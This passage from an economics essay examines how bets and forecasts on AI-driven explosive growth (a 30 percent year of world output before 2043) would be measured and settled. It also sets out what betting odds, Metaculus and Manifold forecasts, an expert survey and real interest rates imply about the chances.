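The choice between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP) matters most when growth differs between rich and poor countries. Callen finds in *Purchasing Power Parity* that the choice greatly affects measured world growth but has little effect on measured growth in the advanced economies as a group. A surge confined to the United States and China could therefore raise measured gross world product by 30 percent in a year at market rates but not at PPP.

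Even two series that use market exchange rates can differ. The World Bank adds up national outputs in constant 2015 dollars, according to a copy of its data at Our World in Data. The *World Economic Outlook (WEO)* (2025) explains that the IMF's market-rate series weights each country by its average output in dollars over three years. If the United States alone boomed, growing 50 percent a year with prices unchanged, this averaging would delay the world's first 30 percent year from the fifth year of the boom to the sixth.

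The rule about the previous peak adds a practical difficulty because it compares levels of output. The IMF does not publish a world total at constant prices in a common currency (*Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025), so anyone using its data would have to calculate the levels by compounding yearly growth rates.

The first figures for 2042 will also be incomplete. The IMF normally calculates a group's growth only when it has data for at least 90 percent of the group by weight, and its staff fill gaps with their own estimates. The World Bank's *Methodologies* describes a rule for totals that assumes missing countries stay the same size relative to those that have reported. Suppose countries with three quarters of world output reported growth of 38 percent, and the late reporters had grown by 3 percent. The rule would at first put world growth at 38 percent, and the complete data would lower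 it to 29 percent.

Revisions can continue for years. BEA's annual updates usually cover the latest five years, and the IMF warns that even figures it marks as actual may change. Early estimates would probably be less accurate than usual during a surge, because they rely on older patterns. BEA, for example, divides shops' sales among products using proportions from an economic census held every five years. A revision of 1 or 2 percentage points could decide the outcome only if growth were close to 30 percent.

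### How the bets handle these problems

Moll and Ho's bet about the United States has the most precise rules for settling it. The table compares those rules with the terms of two other bets and Barnett's forecasting question.

| | Which figures count | Revisions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Caplan | No source named | No rule | Nobody named |
| Barnett's question on Manifold | World Bank, IMF, United Nations or another highly credible institution | No rule | Barnett, who may exclude sources |
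| Moll and Ho's bet | One BEA series for real GDP per person | Ignored once the bet is settled | A neutral arbiter if the result is disputed |
| Caplan and Karnofsky | Real GWP "conceptually, as opposed to officially" | No rule | Caplan |

Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the fast-growth side wins as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter. If the release shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for BEA's third estimate of that quarter. Only human beings count as population under the terms, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

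Barnett's bet with Caplan specifies much less, so they could disagree about whether to use market exchange rates or PPP, and about how long to wait for the figures. The deadline is 1 January 2043, but the IMF normally publishes its full reports in April and October, so its first full report after the deadline would probably come in April 2043. Barnett has said that the bet is about his Manifold question, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, which suggests using its criteria. Under those criteria, one credible source showing the required rise is enough, which favours Barnett's side if sources disagree.

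In the bet with Karnofsky, Caplan promises to count "weird" production that official figures might omit, such as large amounts of equipment that AI systems build in space and no person buys or uses. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that output reached the required level, even without an official figure. This protects Karnofsky from losing because of a gap in the statistics, but it relies on Caplan to judge his own bet fairly. It also assumes that a true figure for real GWP exists, which Trammell denies. In the computing example, a judge who knew every price and quantity would still have to choose between saying that output doubled and saying that it grew twentyfold.

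### A recorded surge with little change in living standards

Official figures could also show 30 percent growth in a year when most people hardly noticed a change, and quality adjustment is one possible cause. Korinek and McKelvey propose a separate measure, "AI GDP", which treats AI as a country trading with the human economy. It grew by about 2,600 percent a year in real terms in 2024 and 2025. If consumers bought AI services directly and statisticians accepted the quality adjustment, services growing at that rate would need to make up only about 2.5 percent of all spending to raise GDP by 30 percent in a year under an annual Fisher index, or about 8 percent with continuously updated weights. American AI GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, or 0.8 percent of the economy.

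Official statistics are unlikely to record a 30 percent year under present practice, because statistical offices adjust for quality cautiously. Korinek and McKelvey note that even a fall of 20 to 30 percent a year in a quality-adjusted price is exceptional. But a change of method in the 2030s could affect the outcome of a bet on this question more than a change in the economy.

New accounting rules could have a similar effect. The 2025 revision of the international standards for national accounts recommends recording data as an asset, according to Coyle and Poquiz. Output would then appear to jump if someone compared a figure under the new rules with an earlier peak under the old ones. Unlike the asset transfers that inflated Ireland's GDP in 2015, this change could also raise the world total, but statistical offices can prevent the apparent jump by recalculating earlier years under the new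 rules.

A boom in investment could raise output by 30 percent, without any accounting error, and still leave living standards unchanged for a while. If the world now produces 100 units of output, consuming 75 and investing 25, raising investment to 55 would bring output to 130 with no increase in consumption. Barnett would be close to winning, but people would benefit only when the new robots and data centres began producing things for them.

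A policy that made people worse off could even raise recorded growth. Trammell considers a future in which natural beaches and historical artefacts, whose supply is fixed, take up so much of people's spending that they hold GDP growth down. A ban on renting them out would remove them from the GDP calculation, and recorded growth could explode again.

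## What bets, surveys and interest rates imply about the odds

The figures for 2042 are more than sixteen years away, but the terms on which people bet already give some idea of how likely they think a 30 percent year is. Barnett risks $500 to win $2,000 from Caplan. If p is the probability of a 30 percent year, Barnett gains on average when

2,000 × p > 500 × (1 − p),

which means when p is above 20 percent. Caplan gains on average when it is below 20 percent. The Sanders bet has the same odds and so the same break-even point, although p then includes the chance of a jump in energy use. A bet shows only which side of the break-even point each person is on. Sanders puts the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 percent, so he could have offered Barnett far better terms.

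### Why 20 percent is only a rough reading

The calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same whoever wins, but a year of 30 percent growth would change both the value of the shares and how much the winner needs them. Suppose the S&P 500 is five times as high after explosive growth as after ordinary growth. Barnett's possible winnings in dollars are then twenty times his possible loss, so he breaks even if the probability of such a year is about 5 percent.

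If Barnett's other wealth is also five times as large, each extra dollar matters less to him. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to wealth, the two effects cancel and the break-even point is 20 percent again. If it is inversely proportional to the square of wealth, as in Korinek and Suh's model, where η is 2, he breaks even only at 56 percent. Caplan, his opponent, would also be much richer if he lost, and writes that he really hopes to lose. He could therefore sensibly accept the bet even if he put the chance of a 30 percent year somewhat above 20 percent.

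Share prices also may not track output, since new companies outside the index could earn most of the profits, or governments could tax those profits heavily. The stakes are small, and both men may value the publicity more than the money.

### Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold

On Metaculus, volunteers make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. In November 2025, 43 of them gave Caplan an 85 percent chance of winning his bet, which implies a 15 percent chance of a year with growth above 30 percent. The forecast was also 85 percent in December 2024, when 37 people had answered and the middle half of their answers ran from 75 to 92 percent.

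Forecasters give much higher odds when they assume capable AI. In October 2025, 174 people forecasting on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) put the chance of 30 percent growth in at least one of the fifteen years after human-level AI at 58 percent. This is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for a world with widespread automation. But if human-level AI arrived in 2035, growth as late as 2050 would still count on Metaculus, though it would come after Barnett's deadline.

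In November 2025, 114 forecasters on another question, Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), gave a median date of January 2055 for the first year of 30 percent growth and a 25 percent chance that it would come by December 2035. A straight line between those two points gives about a 34 percent chance before 2043, more than twice the figure implied by the question on Caplan's bet. For energy use, which matters only in the Sanders bet, 40 forecasters saw a 25 percent chance of a 30 percent jump by April 2038.

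Traders on Manifold gave the highest odds. The price in Barnett's market, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, implied a 45 percent chance of this happening before 2043.

| Question | Date | People | Chance of a 30 percent year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, Caplan's bet | November 2025 | 43 | 15% before 2043 |
| Metaculus, year of the first 30 percent year | November 2025 | 114 | About 34% before 2043 |
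| Metaculus, if human-level AI arrives | October 2025 | 174 | 58% within fifteen years |
| Manifold, before 2043 | July 2025 | 30 | 45% |
| Manifold, before 2035 | May 2025 | 44 | 25% |
| Manifold, before 2027 | July 2025 | 19 | 3% |

These forecasts contradict each other, and others on the same sites add to the inconsistency. A June 2026 list of related questions in Metaculus' *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* gives a median of 11.3 percent for the fastest annual growth this century. In an earlier copy of the fastest-growth question, which Barnett wrote in 2020, 51 forecasters gave only about a 25 percent chance of a year above 30 percent by 2100. Yet forecasters who were asked when such a year would come thought it as likely as not by 2055. The median date for growth above 6 percent is January 2053, so on these medians growth would rise from 6 to 30 percent in two years.

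Forecasts of what follows AGI are just as inconsistent. In July 2026, 69 people answering Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* expected output to jump 25 percent above its previous peak about 3.4 years after AGI. But the median forecast for growth five years after AGI was only 6 percent in June 2026. A year earlier, the median of 32 forecasts in Metaculus' *Five years after AGI* (2024) was 9.4 percent. With so few forecasters, a few new or revised answers can move the median a lot.

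In October 2025, 92 forecasters gave a 43 percent chance that world output will double within four years at some time before 2050 (Kiely 2020, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*). Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19 percent a year, so it could happen without output growing 30 percent in any single year.

Manifold's prices are even less reliable. In December 2025, its traders gave a 45 percent chance of a 30 percent year before 2043, but only a 28 percent chance that world growth would exceed 21 percent in any year this century, which a 30 percent year would also do. Two months later the same 21 percent question stood at 58 percent. In *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000%*, 14 traders gave a 14 percent chance that output would grow more than a hundredfold in a single year before 2035. They gave a 3 percent chance of such a year before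 2027, the same as for growth of only 30 percent.

Traders have little reason to correct the price of a bet that pays out so late. Someone certain in July 2025 that no year before 2043 would see 30 percent growth could buy "no" at 55 and receive 100 in early 2043. They would earn about 3.5 percent a year in play money, unless the price moved and they sold earlier.

The 15 percent on Caplan's bet is the most useful of these figures because the question matches the bet exactly. Its stability over a year is weak evidence of quality, though, since many forecasters may not have returned to revise their answers. It also predates the rise in AI agents' success at research during 2026. Views do not seem to have changed much by June 2026, when the median forecast for world growth in 2030 was 4.4 percent. A path that accelerates steadily to 30 percent in 2042 would need 5.3 percent growth in 2030.

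### What economists expect

Economists expect much less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of US economic growth made by four groups of experts and a sample of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Its "superforecasters" have exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, and its AI experts work at AI companies or on AI policy.

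All the groups expected growth of about 2.5 percent a year up to 2030, slightly more than most official forecasts. They also forecast growth in a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Robots in this scenario can work in any home or factory. The table gives median forecasts of average yearly growth from 2045 to 2049.

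| Group | People | Growth expected overall | Growth after rapid AI progress | 80 percent interval after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 52 | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 401 | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. Even in that scenario, they expected growth similar to that of the decades after the Second World War. Karger and colleagues note that no group forecast growth near 30 percent, although a few AI experts expected well above 10 percent.

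The economists gave largely the same reasons as Caplan and Clancy, but also mentioned ageing populations and trade wars. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, adds that several economists doubted whether a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth at all. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

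The survey is less informative about a single year. Respondents forecast average growth over 2025 to 2029 and 2045 to 2049, so neither average would include a brief surge in 2041. If growth were 30 percent in one year of the later period and 3.5 percent in the other four, the average would be 8.3 percent, which is above the economists' interval but inside the AI experts'.

The economists who answered may also be unrepresentative. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and used answers from 121, though they adjusted the economists' results for experience and region. They also suspect that some people stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently, so low forecasts may partly reflect those rates as well as judgements about AI.

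### Whether experts disagree about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. To test this, Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84 percent was uncertainty within each economist's forecast. Another 16.1 percent came from disagreement about how much growth the same AI progress would produce. Only 0.3 percent came from disagreement about how likely each scenario for AI progress was.

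A quarter of the economists gave the rapid AI scenario a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. But the median economist expected growth to 2030 to be only 0.7 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in a moderate one. Moving 13 percentage points of probability, about the gap between 6.7 and 20 percent, from the moderate scenario to the rapid one therefore raises expected growth by less than 0.1 points. The economists disagreed far more about growth within the rapid scenario, where the middle half of their forecasts ran from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

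The result depends on most economists expecting AI to have little effect. Someone who expected 30 percent growth after rapid progress would raise the same forecast by 3.6 points after the same change in probability. So the small share attributed to disagreement about AI applies to the economists surveyed, and would probably be larger in a group that included many people like Barnett.

Each scenario also combines several abilities, so two economists could imagine quite different robots in the rapid scenario. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics would then be about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because the written answers that departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in computer work and slower progress in robotics. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 also gave rapid progress higher odds but made similar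 growth forecasts.

This makes it less likely that better AI alone will persuade economists of Barnett's view. Many would want to see AI raise output first.

### Two later bets

The bet that Moll and Ho made with MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen in August 2026 involves much more money. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the fast-growth side risks $60,000 and its opponents risk $240,000, of which $200,000 is Ho's. The odds are 4 to 1, so the break-even probability is again 20 percent, this time for 15 percent growth in American output per person within a year by the end of 2033.

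The 20 percent is a less distorted measure of belief about the odds than the figure from Barnett's bets. The stakes rise with consumer prices instead of share prices, and a 15 percent jump in income would not greatly change what a dollar is worth to the winners. If MacAskill wins, his $40,000 goes to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so his own wealth hardly matters. However, the bet has no escrow, so payment depends on the reputations of the people involved.

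If the fast-growth side won, a 30 percent year before 2043 would become much more likely, because US growth would have reached 15 percent about nine years before the deadline. The boom would still have to speed up and spread to other countries. A loss would be weaker evidence against a 30 percent year. On the steadily accelerating path to 30 percent in 2042, growth is only about 8 percent in 2033, so Barnett could lose the bet to Moll and Ho in early 2034 and world growth could still reach 30 percent in 2042.

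In Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, Caplan stands to lose $5,000 and Karnofsky $1,000, both adjusted for inflation, so Karnofsky breaks even if he has about a 17 percent chance of winning. He wins if output quadruples or if it falls to half its 2024 level, so the chance he assigns to quadrupling could be well below 17 percent. If he thought a collapse had a 5 percent chance, he would need only a 12 percent chance of quadrupling to break even.

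Karnofsky could win through a collapse, which would make a 30 percent year before 2043 less likely, or through a quadrupling of output, which would make one more likely but would not guarantee it. On the steadily accelerating path, output passes four times its 2024 level in 2040, two years before the first 30 percent year. Karnofsky thinks his side of the bet would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period.

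### The argument from interest rates

Bond investors have far more money at stake than any of these bettors. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates, which are what lenders earn above inflation, would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates must rise until enough people will lend. The fear that AI will kill everyone has the same effect, because savings would then be useless.

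A standard formula for the effect of growth is

real interest rate = impatience + η × growth of consumption per person.

If impatience is 1 percent a year and η is 1, ordinary growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) uses different values and calculates that rates would settle at about 35 percent at 30 percent growth.

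Real interest rates for 30 to 50 year horizons were low when Chow and colleagues wrote. They thought either markets were right that transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Rates have risen a great deal since. The best measure is the yield on TIPS, American government bonds whose value rises with consumer prices. The 30-year yield was −0.6 percent at the end of 2021, according to Richter (2026), *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*. By 23 November 2026 it was 3.19 percent, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), from the financial site aktiencheck.de. The ten-year yield was 2.78 percent, about one percentage point higher than a year before. Four days earlier, the American Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at 2.903 percent, the highest yield at a ten-year TIPS auction since July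 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

The 10-year and 30-year yields imply an average real rate of about 3.4 percent between 2036 and 2056. Investors clearly do not regard explosive growth in those years as the most likely outcome, but yields this low are compatible with a substantial chance of it. Suppose lenders see a 15 percent chance that within 30 years they will be dead, or so rich that repayment is worthless to them. To compensate, the repayment in the other 85 percent of cases has to be about 1.18 times as large (1 / 0.85). Spread over 30 years, that adds only 0.54 percentage points to the yearly yield. A 50 percent chance would add 2.3 points.

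A single 30 percent year followed by ordinary growth would have an even smaller effect on interest rates. Lenders would be only about a quarter richer than without it, so they would still value repayment. If η is 1, a 15 percent chance of such a year adds about 0.1 percentage points to the 30-year yield. By comparison, the ten-year yield recently rose by 0.25 points in four trading days. Bond prices are therefore useful evidence against confident predictions of lasting explosive growth, but almost no help in judging whether Barnett will win his bet.

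Current yields also have several explanations unrelated to AI. Richter attributes the very low yield of 2021 largely to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which bought a large part of the fairly small TIPS market during the pandemic. Yields rose when it stopped buying and began to reduce its holdings. Investors also worry about inflation and growing government debt. *US-Anleihen* (2026), a report from aktiencheck.de, attributes the jump in yields in November 2026 mainly to investors' expectation that the Federal Reserve would keep raising its own interest rate. According to another aktiencheck.de report, also titled *US-Anleihen* (2026), the figures cannot separate expected rate rises from an extra premium for debt and uncertainty.

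High real yields have been a poor sign of coming growth before. The ten-year TIPS yield peaked at 4.41 percent in January 2000, near the end of the dot-com boom, and no surge in output followed.

Some economists doubt that expected AI growth has to raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to more than 20 percent. This can happen because workers who expect AI to replace them have good reason to save in safe bonds, even if the economy as a whole is about to grow rapidly.

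Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can bring new products as well as more of the old ones. Money may then be more useful later, which is a reason to save. Rothschild, for example, would have gained more from saving for antibiotics than from extra spending in 1836.

Evidence on how bond yields react to AI news is mixed. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that American bond yields fell around the release of major AI models, mostly closed ones that only their developers can modify. Under the simple argument, this would mean the releases made investors expect slower growth or less danger. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models that anyone can download and change, and found that long-term yields rose after those releases. The pattern was similar for ordinary government bonds, corporate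 bonds and TIPS. If different kinds of AI progress push yields in different directions, investors' expectations of an AI boom could have either grown or shrunk while real yields have risen since 2021.
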